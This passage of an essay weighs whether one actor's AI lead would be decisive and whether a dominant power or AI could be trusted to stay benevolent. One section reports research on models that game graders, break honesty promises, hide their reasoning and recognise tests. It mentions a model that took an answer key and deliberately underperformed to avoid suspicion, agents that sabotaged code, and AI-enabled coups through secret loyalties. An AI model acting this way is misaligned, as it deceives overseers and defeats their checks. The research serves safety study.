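When the follower copies the leader, *a* and *d* are negative and the gaps tend to close. *b* measures how much a country improves its AI by using it, and *c* measures how much better AI leads to wider use. If *a* is positive, AI improves itself faster than others can copy it, and the lead grows. If *a* and *d* are both negative, the lead grows only when *b* × *c* is greater than *a* × *d*. Suppose copying alone would close each gap by 20 per cent a year, so that *a* × *d* is 0.04. The leader pulls away if *b* and *c* are both 0.9, because their product is 0.81, but the follower catches up if both are 0.1, because their product is only 0.01.

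Nobody knows the true parameter values, so Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The follower caught up in only about a fifth of them, whether the leader's head start was three months or two years. The longer head start raised the share of runs in which the leader became at least 100 times richer than the follower within twenty years, from 46 to 62 per cent when investment adjusted quickly and from 39 to 58 per cent when it adjusted slowly. Going by this model, Anthropic's lead of 12 to 24 months would affect how far the leader pulled ahead much more than whether it did.

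These percentages are not probabilities. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so in five-eighths of the runs AI was already improving itself faster than others could copy it. Those runs make up 96 per cent of the ones that reached the hundredfold gap. Where the lead grew less dramatically, the growth was often very mild, and on average the leader was only about 30 per cent richer after twenty years. The model also assumes that AI can replace human workers completely, and it leaves out alliances. Its main lesson is that a lead probably lasts if self-improvement outpaces copying, and often fades if it doesn't.

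Amodei reports that AI has begun to speed up its own development, which makes self-improvement more likely, but the follower's AI can do the same. Followers have historically caught up by copying. Sytsma's shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives the examples of British machinery and American semiconductors, and NDTV reports that China has kept narrowing the gap in AI despite American controls. Chips may be an exception, as Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei would make only 4 per cent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026. The gap in chips could therefore widen while the gap between models shrinks.

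Even a large lead may not be decisive. In an article for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to achieve its goals. He also mentions the people of North Sentinel Island, who have Stone Age technology and have driven off every attempt at contact. That example is less convincing, because India could land troops there, but it couldn't change the islanders' lives against their will without doing harm it is unwilling to do.

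The argument is also about the leading power's lead over its rivals, which is the wrong gap to consider if we care about the smaller country. That country would be far behind the leading power however close the rivals were. A close rival might even help it. If two powers can both supply AI and medicines, the smaller country's ministers can turn down one and go to the other, provided the two don't agree to divide their customers. Even if some power is bound to be far ahead of the smaller country, there could be more than one such power.

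### Which candidate, and what a race would risk

Anthropic cites repression and safety as reasons for preferring democracies. China's government already uses AI to censor speech and to track ethnic minorities in Xinjiang. By Anthropic's count, only three of thirteen leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025. When American government testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

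This is real but weak evidence of how either government would treat a foreign country. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* notes that Amodei fears China partly because it is an autocracy with a surveillance state at home. Britain had elections, courts and a free press while it ruled India and Egypt. Freedom at home can still help foreigners, because citizens can protest against what their government does abroad, as Americans did during the Vietnam War. But such protest restrains a government slowly, and only when voters care.

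People in the smaller country might disagree about which hegemon was least bad. Suppose one wants to reform their marriage law, and another ignores family life but forbids criticism of itself. The elders might well prefer the second, while a young woman who needs their consent to marry might prefer the first. A journalist would have reason to fear the second, even if she also disliked being told how to live.

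Trying to win can also make a disaster more likely. China's foreign ministry accused Amodei of "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called his essay a Cold War playbook, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Bauschard warns that if China's leaders expected the United States to gain an overwhelming advantage, they might act against Taiwan or American AI projects while they still could. Mateusz adds that both sides could end up worse off if neither could gain the decisive advantage they were racing for.

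A calculation with made-up numbers shows what the choice between racing and holding back depends on. In this example, if the democracies hold back, they have a 50 per cent chance of ending up ahead and the world has a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they race, these chances rise to 80 and 15 per cent. A world led by the better candidate scores 100 and a catastrophe scores 0.

| Score for a world led by the worse candidate | Expected score if the democracies hold back | Expected score if they race |
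|---|---|---|
| 20 | 57 | 71 |
| 60 | 76 | 78 |
| 80 | 86 | 82 |

Racing is clearly better only if the worse candidate would be terrible. If it would only be disappointing, the added danger outweighs the benefit of getting the better hegemon. People who disagree about racing may therefore agree on which hegemon is better but disagree about how much better it is or how dangerous racing would be. The calculation also assumes that one actor must become dominant. Anyone who thinks rivals could share control or stay roughly equal would add a third option, which might score higher than the other two.

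### A hegemon pays for what everyone needs

A public good benefits people whether or not they help to pay for it. Clean air is an example, and so is an early warning of a pandemic. Some scholars of international relations think the world gets enough of these goods only when one country dominates:

1. The world needs certain public goods, such as a stable economy.
2. Countries of similar size supply too few of them, because each hopes that the others will pay.
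3. Only a hegemon gains enough from them to pay for them alone.
4. So the world needs a hegemon.

This argument, known as hegemonic stability theory, grew out of the economic historian Charles Kindleberger's study of the Great Depression. He thought the slump was so deep and long because Britain could no longer steady the world economy and the United States was not yet willing to. *Hegemonic Stability Theory*, an assessment of the evidence, quotes his conclusion that there has to be "a stabilizer, one stabilizer". Other scholars extended the theory to money. They credited British power for the nineteenth-century gold standard and American power for the fixed exchange rates that lasted until 1971, according to *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System*.

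Suppose a global defence against engineered pandemics costs $100 billion and brings $300 billion in benefits, shared in proportion to the size of each country's economy. If the world had ten countries with equal economies, each would gain $30 billion, so none would pay the whole cost. If one country had 60 per cent of the world economy, it would gain $180 billion, so it would be worth its while to pay the whole cost, even though the others would be protected for free.

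The political scientists Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner put more weight on security. A middling power may fear that open trade will strengthen its rivals, whereas a hegemon can open its markets at little risk to itself.

The main reply is that, in the same example, ten equal countries could each pay $10 billion and gain $30 billion if each trusted the others to do their part. In *After Hegemony* (1984), the political scientist Robert Keohane argued that international institutions can supply much of that trust, because they let governments see who is keeping a promise and make further agreements easier to reach. A hegemon may help set up these institutions, but they are easier to maintain than to create, so they can outlast its dominance. For instance, after fixed exchange rates collapsed in 1971, governments kept the trade agreement they had made in the 1940s and expanded it into the World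 Trade Organization.

A few strong countries can also share the work of a hegemon. *Hegemons, Leaders and Followers* (Hausken and Plümper, 1997) uses game theory to show how several leaders may supply a public good together. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* argues that a group of great powers can stabilise the world economy if they belong to an institution that shapes their behaviour. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, worked together to eradicate smallpox while they were still rivals. The Soviet Union proposed the campaign in 1958 and gave much of the vaccine, while the United States contributed money and experts. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

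These replies weaken the claim that only a hegemon will pay. They don't show that countries of equal power would manage just as well, since the smallpox campaign relied on two very large donors. Keohane's argument also leaves a role for a hegemon in setting up institutions, which matters for AI because few of the institutions that would govern it exist yet.

Many of the benefits people expect from powerful AI are not public goods. A company can refuse to sell a patient a cancer drug, so the drug has a market, and governments don't need a hegemon to pay for it. Preventing an AI-made pandemic is much closer to a public good. A new marriage law for the smaller country is not a public good in any useful sense, because the elders and the reformers disagree about whether it would be a benefit.

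In *Toward a Neo-Reaganite Foreign Policy* (1996), the American conservative writers William Kristol and Robert Kagan called for the United States to exercise "benevolent global hegemony", supplying both order and values. They complained that Americans had accepted decline while other nations still treated the United States as a hegemon. Some conservatives objected at once. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Why Some Neo-Cons Are Wrong About U.S. Foreign Policy* (1997) described the idea as a crusade and denied that Ronald Reagan would have recognised it as his own.

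Kristol and Kagan later argued in *The Present Danger*, in The National Interest, that what Americans call international norms are American and western European principles, and that other powers would replace them if American influence weakened. That may well be true, but a hegemon that judges the international order by its own principles will find itself benevolent almost whatever it does. An actor strong enough to provide public goods without help can also impose public harms without help. Both men supported the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many allied governments opposed and which helped to destabilise the region.

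The theory explains why a rich country might pay for things that others need, but not why it should also be able to overrule them. The leading power could fund a disease-warning network that the smaller country's doctors helped to run, which would take a great deal of money but no authority over the elders. In practice, the country that pays usually wants a say. The hegemon's defenders need to show that the goods would disappear if it had to share decisions about them with everyone else.

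### Dangerous technology needs a single enforcer

The remaining argument is about weapons that individuals or small groups might be able to make.

1. Technology will eventually put the means of mass destruction in many people's hands.
2. Defences will not be good enough to protect everyone.
3. So somebody must stop dangerous people everywhere before they act.
4. Only a power without serious rivals can do that.
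5. So the world needs a hegemon.

Nick Bostrom gave the best-known account of the danger in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and large factories, but nobody knew this beforehand. If people could have made them by baking sand in a microwave oven, cities might not have survived.

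Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. In this condition, states cannot reliably stop their citizens from secretly doing what nearly everyone condemns, the world has no reliable way to solve its hardest problems of cooperation, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation if they could.

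The risk of catastrophe depends heavily on how many people have the weapon. If ten governments could each cause a catastrophe, and each had a one in a thousand chance of doing so in any year, the yearly risk would be about 1 per cent. If a million people could, and each had only a one in a million chance, the yearly risk would be about 63 per cent.

For weapons that easy to make, Bostrom considers very effective policing of individuals and some form of global governance. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, which AI would monitor for signs of weapon-making. He presents this as a possible response to an extreme danger, without claiming to have proved the hypothesis, and he recognises that the same system could serve a tyrant.

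Some writers on AI risk now argue that AI will produce weapons of this sort and that attackers will have the advantage. Releasing two pandemics at once costs less than preparing for both. Training an AI of a given ability also becomes cheaper over time, so the longer governments wait, the more people they have to watch. AI can help defenders too. With help from Claude Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed more Firefox security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic. But better software doesn't protect people from a pandemic, and the argument applies if even one devastating weapon has no good defence.

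Not everyone who makes this argument wants a single hegemon. In one version, the American and Chinese governments jointly keep the most dangerous AI to themselves and let everyone else use safer systems. Its supporters think most people might still live very well, because AI would make goods so cheap that a few kind people among the rulers could provide for everybody. Even if that prediction is right, most people would be in the position of a slave with a kind master, living comfortably but with no control over their rulers.

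Other writers expect military rivalry to end with one dominant power or coalition, whether by treaty or by war. They think the winner should then stop developing more capable AI, perhaps for a century, since it would have no rivals left. AI about as capable as people could enforce the ban. Enforcement is a narrower job than building a trustworthy superintelligence, so it may be safer to give to a machine. These writers prefer a broad agreement that leaves countries free to govern themselves except on weapons and advanced AI.

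A pause of this kind would remove one excuse for recklessness, but it depends on the winner choosing to stop when nobody could force it to. The enforcers would also need enough power to defeat any country that tried to switch off its share of the monitoring. With that power, they could overrule the smaller country's elders about marriage as easily as about weapons, even if their orders covered only weapons.

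There is also some reason to doubt the prediction that rivalry must end in a single power. In 1950 Bertrand Russell wrote that, unless something quite unforeseen occurred, the century would end with human extinction, a collapse into barbarism or a single world government. None of these happened. Both superpowers came to believe that nuclear war was unwinnable, and they agreed to limit some of their weapons. The precedent is only partly reassuring, because deterrence between two governments wouldn't stop a million individuals.

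Treaties are the main alternative to a single enforcer. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s; today nine do. One reason there aren't more is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the United States and the Soviet Union both supported while they were rivals. It combined inspections with help for civilian nuclear power. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme after signing it. Treaties with inspections can fail too, as when North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and later tested a bomb.

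Whether an AI treaty could work therefore depends largely on whether inspectors could catch cheating. For now, training the strongest models takes huge numbers of chips that only a few companies can make, and inspectors could try to count those chips. Cheating will become harder to catch this way as developers learn to do more with fewer chips. Inspectors might also leak secrets, and the United States would have to give up some of its lead.

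Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* argues that a system that excludes much of the world will struggle to verify compliance or to seem legitimate. Amodei agrees that slowing AI worldwide will require cooperation with China. A hegemon that excluded China would face a worse problem, because it would first have to intimidate or defeat a nuclear-armed country, and so risk a catastrophe like the one it was meant to prevent. The case is different once someone has already won, since refusing to enforce anything would not undo the victory.

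A treaty also needs somebody to act against a country that refuses inspection. If the smaller country hid a weapons laboratory, its neighbours would have good reason to want it closed, by force if nothing else worked. But several governments could close it together, under a mandate limited to the laboratory. Keeping such a group from dominating the countries it polices is a separate problem, but it might be solved without putting any single government in charge.

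### How strong the arguments are

The case for backing the least bad candidate depends most on the claim that one actor's lead will become decisive. This is possible, but nobody has shown that it is likely, because the leader's AI would have to improve itself faster than rivals could copy it. The claim that a democratic leader is preferable to an authoritarian one is better supported, at least on safety and repression. The claim that racing is worth the danger is the weakest of the three, since it depends on guesses about how Beijing would react and how bad a Chinese lead would be.

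The public goods argument starts from a strong premise, that countries often leave others to pay, but its claim that only a hegemon will pay is weak because groups of states have paid for important goods together. The argument is most persuasive where an institution doesn't exist yet and one rich country could get it started.

The argument from dangerous weapons is strongest if a black ball exists, because the harm could be enormous and irreversible. Whether one exists is unknown. Even if one does, the argument supports enforcement much better than it supports a single enforcer. The case for a single enforcer becomes compelling only if inspections cannot work and rivals cannot agree. People might then reasonably accept a hegemon they could not control, but they would be accepting domination to avoid something worse.

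## Whether benevolence can be checked and would last

Anyone who accepts a hegemon they cannot control is relying on its character. Even people who think somebody must lead can doubt that the winners of an AI race would be kind or stay kind, or that the winners' own citizens could still restrain them.

### Whether the winner would be kind

Suppose two equally capable companies each build a model that looks slightly dangerous. One spends six months testing its model, while the other releases its own immediately. If this happens five times, the careful company ends up two and a half years behind. The winner of this race will probably be an organisation that puts winning first and is good at justifying it, though it need not be cruel.

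Competition can also favour good behaviour, if customers and researchers prefer a company they trust. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", though he accepts that commercial incentives can produce the opposite. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere. But he thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and the company would revise them if they got in its way.

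Outsiders mostly have to judge by conduct, and the conduct they can observe comes from actors still constrained by rivals, voters and courts. Suppose a smaller country thinks the leading power is equally likely to be benevolent or self-interested. A benevolent power would behave well in 99 years out of 100, and a self-interested one in 95 while it had rivals, because bad behaviour would drive the smaller country towards them. By Bayes' rule, a year of good behaviour raises the probability of benevolence from 50 to only 51 per cent, and ten such years raise it to 60 per cent.

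Without restraints, a self-interested leading power might behave well in only 30 years out of 100. A single good year would then raise the probability that the power is benevolent to 77 per cent. But by the time the smaller country could collect this better evidence, it could no longer do much about a bad result.

The United States was fairly close to unrestrained between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had atomic bombs. It did not use them to dictate terms to the Soviet Union, which counts in its favour. But at first it had only a handful of bombs, its voters wanted their soldiers home, and the Red Army could have overrun much of Western Europe.

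### What behaviour reveals about a model's motives

The same difficulty arises if the leading power is an AI system. Developers train models partly by having an automated grader score their answers and reinforcing those that score well. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards good conduct, the model behaves identically in either case.

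Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI on a way to tell whether a model is seeking reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) used an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training. The researchers trained some copies of each version on invented documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and trained other copies on documents saying the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest with its supervisor.

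| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The two columns together suggest that the late version of o3 was mainly paying more attention to the grader. The last column alone would suggest that training had made it more honest. Safety training might have changed this, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others.

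Reading a model's written reasoning helps but is not enough. In related tests, Højmark and colleagues found that the two versions wrote about their graders in 30 to 32 per cent of runs but acted to please them in 39 to 42 per cent, so in some runs they acted to please the graders without mentioning them. They also cite a case, disclosed by Anthropic, in which its model Claude Mythos obtained an answer key without permission. The model deliberately submitted a worse answer because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

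Capable models may also recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI reports that, late in one training run, its researchers sometimes could not tell whether a model thought it was being evaluated. According to *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, there is evidence that models sometimes consider how training will shape later versions of themselves when deciding how to act. Such a model might behave well in training to stop its developers from changing its goals.

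Behaviour can expose bad motives more reliably than it can confirm good ones. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code or assisted fraud while working as autonomous agents. One such incident is strong evidence that something is wrong, but a model may pass a thousand tests only because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic says that finding the most worrying behaviour before release remains difficult, and calls the subject "unsettled science".

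Researchers can copy a model, give the copies different beliefs and compare what they do, which is impossible with a government. They could tell one copy that it will lose the next election and another that there will be no more elections. But the smaller country could run this experiment only if the leading power gave it access to the model and the means to retrain it. Otherwise it would have to trust the leading power's report of the results.

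### How long good motives last

Suppose the smaller country is lucky and its leading power really is benevolent. Each year there is some chance *h* that the power turns bad, meaning that it starts to use its position mainly for itself. If *h* stays the same, the chance that this happens at least once in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ.

| Yearly chance of turning bad | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Within 500 years |
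|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% every year | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 1% at first, then falling by a twentieth of itself each year | 8% | 18% | 18% |

Any fixed yearly chance, however small, makes an eventual turn almost certain if the arrangement lasts long enough. If the yearly chance keeps falling fast enough, as in the last row, the cumulative chance levels off. People who expect a benevolent hegemon to last for centuries therefore need a reason to think the yearly chance will keep falling.

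A yearly chance of 1 per cent is not especially pessimistic. That is roughly the rate if power in a democracy changes hands about every eight years and one change in twelve brings in a government that no longer cares about foreigners.

The history of democracies gives some hope that the chance can be very low. The political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in *Modernization: Theories and Facts* (1997) that no democracy had ever collapsed in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. Courts, parties and habits of compromise may also grow stronger with use. But old democracies may be safer as a group only because the fragile ones have already failed. Suppose half of a group of countries have a yearly risk of 2 per cent and the other half 0.1 per cent. The average risk among the survivors will fall over time even though no country has become safer. All these democracies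 also had rivals or allies who could punish them for bad behaviour, and the leading power might have none.

How long a power stays bad matters as much as how often it turns bad. If a good power has a chance *h* of turning bad in any year, and a bad one has a chance *r* of reforming, then in the long run the power is bad for a share *h* / (*h* + *r*) of the time. Suppose *h* is 1 per cent. If voters can soon remove a bad government, so that *r* is 25 per cent, the share is about 4 per cent. If nobody can remove it and *r* is half a per cent, the share is two-thirds. Elections make it much more likely that choosing a bad leader is a temporary mistake, but only if the leader leaves after losing and the harm done in the meantime is reversible.

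An AI system might keep the same values for longer than any government, since it does not age or face election. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers choose for today's models will strongly influence later ones. But today's developers do not promise to keep their models' values constant. OpenAI writes its Model Spec for models up to three months ahead, and Anthropic expects its constitution for Claude to change in important ways. The o3 results also suggest that more training can change what a model responds to without making its visible behaviour worse. If the leading power used one model in every ministry, a change in that model would affect every ministry at once, whereas human officials rarely all change their minds at the same time.

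### What America exports, before and after January 2025

American AI policy is a recent example of an exporter changing its values. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI that made it policy to advance civil rights and equity and directed officials to promote similar safeguards abroad. The following March the United States led the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which used much the same language.

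President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later called for AI free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". At a summit in Paris in February, the United States declined to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, and Vice President JD Vance accused authoritarian governments of using AI to control their citizens and of subsidising cheap technology for export. China's foreign ministry replied that it opposed drawing lines by ideology, according to Global Times' *China opposes drawing lines along ideological differences* (2025). In July, on the day he ordered the exports programme, Trump told federal agencies not to buy models that favour ideas such as diversity, equity and inclusion.

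Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai compared the last three American administrations and noted that Trump's second has put more weight on getting the world to adopt American technology, standards and rules. But they found it just as striking that all three treated China as the main competitor and advanced chips as a matter of national security. American interests seem to have changed much less than the values the country attached to them.

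Americans disagree about whether the change was a correction or a loss, but it is a problem for a buyer either way. If the smaller country had adopted American AI in 2024 because it liked the safeguards, its supplier would have had different priorities a year later, after an election in which the smaller country had no vote. Officials still speak of exporting American values, as William Kimmitt did in 2026, but a buyer would need to ask which administration's values he meant. The change was lawful and peaceful and doesn't show that the United States turned bad, but it shows how quickly an exporter can change its priorities while its technology stays in place abroad.

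### Power over one's own citizens

If voters in the leading power could always remove a bad government, foreigners would have some indirect protection. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that winning a race to artificial superintelligence could destroy that protection. This is part of a broader argument in which they accept the assumptions of people who want America to race, to show that those assumptions count against racing.

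1. People want the United States to win because it is a liberal democracy and its rivals are not.
2. They think superintelligence would let its owner defeat any other state's armed forces.
3. A few people would control it, perhaps in one company or one part of the security services.
4. Those people would have the same advantage over everyone else in their own country.
5. A race makes this worse, because it demands speed and secrecy and leaves no time to design safeguards or consult the public.
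6. So winning could end the democracy that was the reason for wanting to win.

Step 4 needs more support than the paper gives it. Since the 1950s, American presidents have had weapons that could destroy any country on earth, and none has used them to stay in office. Nuclear weapons are useless for arresting judges or counting votes, and a president who wanted to do these things illegally would need thousands of people to help. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow failed partly because an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament.

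Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) explains why AI might be different by describing several ways a small group could seize power with few human helpers. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The people who build military AI could give it a secret loyalty that it would reveal only once the armed forces depended on it. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and hack their way into power. The o3 experiment makes secret loyalty more worrying, since good behaviour in tests would not rule it out.

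None of this is possible yet, because armies still consist mostly of people. It would also be much harder if the legislature, the courts and the opposition had AI about as capable as the government's. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a superintelligence would need principles that override its operators' instructions, so that it could refuse an illegal order as a soldier should. But the more reliably it could refuse illegal orders, the less its operators would control it, and the closer the country would come to having Sparrow's friendly master. If nobody can set effective limits on such a system, Katzke and Futerman think the best remaining outcome may be "enlightened despotism".

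For the smaller country, concentration of power within the leading power raises *h*, because fewer people need to turn bad before the government does. It also lowers *r*, because citizens who might have corrected the government no longer can. The leading power's good record as a democracy would then be weak evidence of how it would behave after winning.

### How the claim looks from Beijing and from countries in neither camp

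In September 2026, Amodei proposed slowing AI down while keeping advanced chips from China, and Beijing did not see the proposal as well-intentioned. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that confrontation over AI would disrupt global governance and benefit nobody, and that all parties should work together. That same weekend, a senior security official accused "certain nations" of using their lead in AI to hold back other countries' innovation, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026).

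The state-run Global Times objected more specifically to the order of events. In its reading, democracies would first "strangle" Chinese AI to widen the gap and only then negotiate a slowdown, as ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026) reported. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* quotes the newspaper's charge that the real aim was to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" and shut China out of global governance. The newspaper also said that excluding China would make it more likely that someone would lose control of AI.

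The complaint about order is partly unfair, since Amodei says his steps need not come strictly in sequence. But he wanted the chip restrictions to continue throughout. The Associated Press reported that Lizzi Lee, an analyst at the Asia Society, asked what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States was restricting China's access to computing power. The day after the essay appeared, President Trump said "whoever wins AI, wins", which supported Beijing's reading better than Amodei's.

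A similar dispute blocked the first attempt to control nuclear weapons. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States would have given up its bombs once an international system of inspection and control was in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each side could see that whichever moved first would have to rely on the other's good faith.

Countries in neither camp complain instead that nobody consulted them. A UN advisory body found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none of seven leading international AI initiatives outside the UN (*Governing AI for Humanity*, 2024). In *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, Vashistha (2026) objects that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. A minister in the smaller country could believe that both great powers meant well and still make this objection.

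Some of the distrust comes from experience. In 2021 rich countries bought far more covid vaccine than they needed, and at the end of that year only about one in ten Africans were fully vaccinated. South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, called it "vaccine apartheid". Governments that remember this may doubt that a country with a cure for cancer would share it promptly.

Defenders of a leading power can reply that much of this distrust is strategic. China wants the chips, so it gains by describing any restriction as an attempt to dominate. It also wants to lead the countries it speaks for. In June 2026, a foreign ministry spokeswoman said AI is "not the exclusive preserve of major powers", according to China Daily. Another text from Fudan University warns that developing countries may stay stuck supplying data and adopting other people's rules. Chinese technology could leave them in the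 same position. Governments outside both camps can also use their distrust to bargain for better terms.

The reply is right about the motives, but a complaint made for selfish reasons can still be true. China's interest in chips doesn't refute its case against a lead if Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't refute the case for one. The complaint about having no say is also easy to check without knowing anyone's motives, and the UN's count supports it.

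### Promises that could be believed

A promise is good evidence of benevolence only if a self-interested power would be unlikely to make it. Any government can announce that it means well. But if there were an 80 per cent chance that a benevolent power would teach the smaller country to make its own medicines, and only a 10 per cent chance that a self-interested one would, then receiving that teaching would raise the smaller country's estimate that the leading power is benevolent from 50 to 89 per cent. Ten years of ordinary good behaviour would raise it far less.

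As his main form of proof, Amodei offered to give outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, the kind of access employees have. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf objects that the law requires bank supervisors, whereas Anthropic volunteered. He also expects poorly paid evaluators to end up wanting jobs at the company they are checking. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff this access and gave up any veto over their reports, though it can still require narrow redactions. That makes the offer more credible, but a company can usually withdraw from inspections it agreed to voluntarily.

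How much trust an agreement between rivals needs depends on what each side expects to gain by winning alone. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with a simple game. Each government scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. If the other side holds back with probability *p*, holding back scores 10*p* on average and racing scores *p* + 1, so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine. Inspections would not have to be very reliable to provide that much assurance.

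The result depends heavily on the score of 2 for racing alone. If racing alone scored 9, each side would need to be more than 50 per cent sure that the other would not race, and if it scored 12, racing would be better whatever the other side did. Katzke and Futerman justify a low score by the risk of war, of losing control of the AI and of tyranny at home. A government convinced that its own dominance would benefit everyone will probably give racing alone a high score. Rivals therefore have a reason not to trust a government that believes in its own benevolence, even if that belief is correct.

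Promises also have to last through a change of government. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on its soil, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Twenty years later, under a different president, Russia broke that promise by annexing Crimea, and Ukraine could not get the weapons back.

The smaller country would be safer if the leading power handed over things it could not take back. If the smaller country's own engineers could make the medicines, and its hospitals held their own copy of the AI that reads their scans, a later, worse government in the leading power could not threaten to cut off either, though it could still send troops.

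## The risk of spreading mistaken values

A leading power could keep every promise it made to a smaller country and still harm it, because a sincere actor can be wrong about what is good. Many missionaries and colonial officials, for example, believed everything they taught.

### Mill on being wrong

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that nobody may silence an opinion just because they are sure it is false. His reasoning is roughly this:

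1. An opinion that somebody wants to silence may be true.
2. Those who want to silence it deny this, but they can be mistaken. Every age has held opinions that later ages found false or even absurd.
3. People correct their mistakes through experience and discussion, and they need discussion to work out what their experience shows.
4. So we have good reason to rely on a belief only while others are free to attack it.
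5. Anyone who silences the critics therefore loses their own grounds for confidence.

He added that confidence often depends on where a person happened to be born. The same causes that made someone a churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking.

Mill considered the reply that governments have to act on uncertain beliefs. Governments have levied bad taxes and fought unjust wars, but nobody concludes that they should never tax or fight. He answered that relying on a belief because it has survived every challenge is very different from assuming it is true in order to prevent a challenge. On this view, the leading power may base its own marriage law on its beliefs and argue for them abroad, but it may not jam the elders' broadcasts.

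Value export can also end criticism without silencing anyone. If the leading power persuaded every society that disagreed with it about marriage, and their children grew up knowing nothing else, the lack of objections would no longer be much evidence that the power's view was right. Mill thought that people who have lived without diversity for some time soon become unable to imagine it.

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* shows how easily a careful thinker can be overconfident. In the chapter that praises variety, Mill wrote that China had stood still for thousands of years and that any further improvement would have to come from foreigners.

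### How a good-looking future could go wrong

A modern version of the argument starts from uncertainty about morality. *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays by the philosopher William MacAskill, partly written with Fin Moorhouse, argues that a future society could fall far short of what it might have been even if everyone in it approved of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that most people since the invention of farming have lived with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women and savage punishment. Often even the victims did not see these practices as wrong.

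Moorhouse and MacAskill think the present is no better in this respect, although people disagree about what the catastrophe is. Opponents of abortion would point to more than 70 million abortions a year, and others to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves emphasise the tens of billions of animals that live in misery on farms.

Moorhouse and MacAskill then imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people, who live in peace and can do almost anything that harms nobody else. These people might still own conscious digital minds. If people gave these minds the vote instead, the minds might soon outnumber them and discard whatever is valuable about human life. Moorhouse and MacAskill think many such questions have no safe answer that would satisfy most moral views.

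To show how much one mistake could matter, they treat the value of a future as the product of several factors, each between 0 and 1. If there are five factors and each is 0.95, the value is 0.77. If one of them drops to 0.1, the value falls to 0.08, even though the factors average 0.78.

The result depends on multiplying the factors. If they were averaged instead, the same mistake would lower the score only from 0.95 to 0.78, and nobody knows which rule is closer to the truth. The scores are also relative to the best future humanity could achieve, so a future that scores 0.08 might be much better than the present. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept a surprising implication of this scale, that we should hope for a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of a near-ideal future and a 40 per cent chance of extinction rather than a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem wonderful. They add that it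 might still be wrong to choose the gamble, but some readers will take the implication as a reason to doubt the measure.

Even if Moorhouse and MacAskill are wrong about the numbers, the leading power could export a serious moral mistake. Its citizens could all be content with the mistake, and neither their contentment nor agreement from abroad would reveal it. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that many countries gave up slavery under British pressure, but pressure can spread bad values as well as good ones. Much past reform also happened because wronged groups protested. Chickens cannot protest, and people could design digital minds that never complained.

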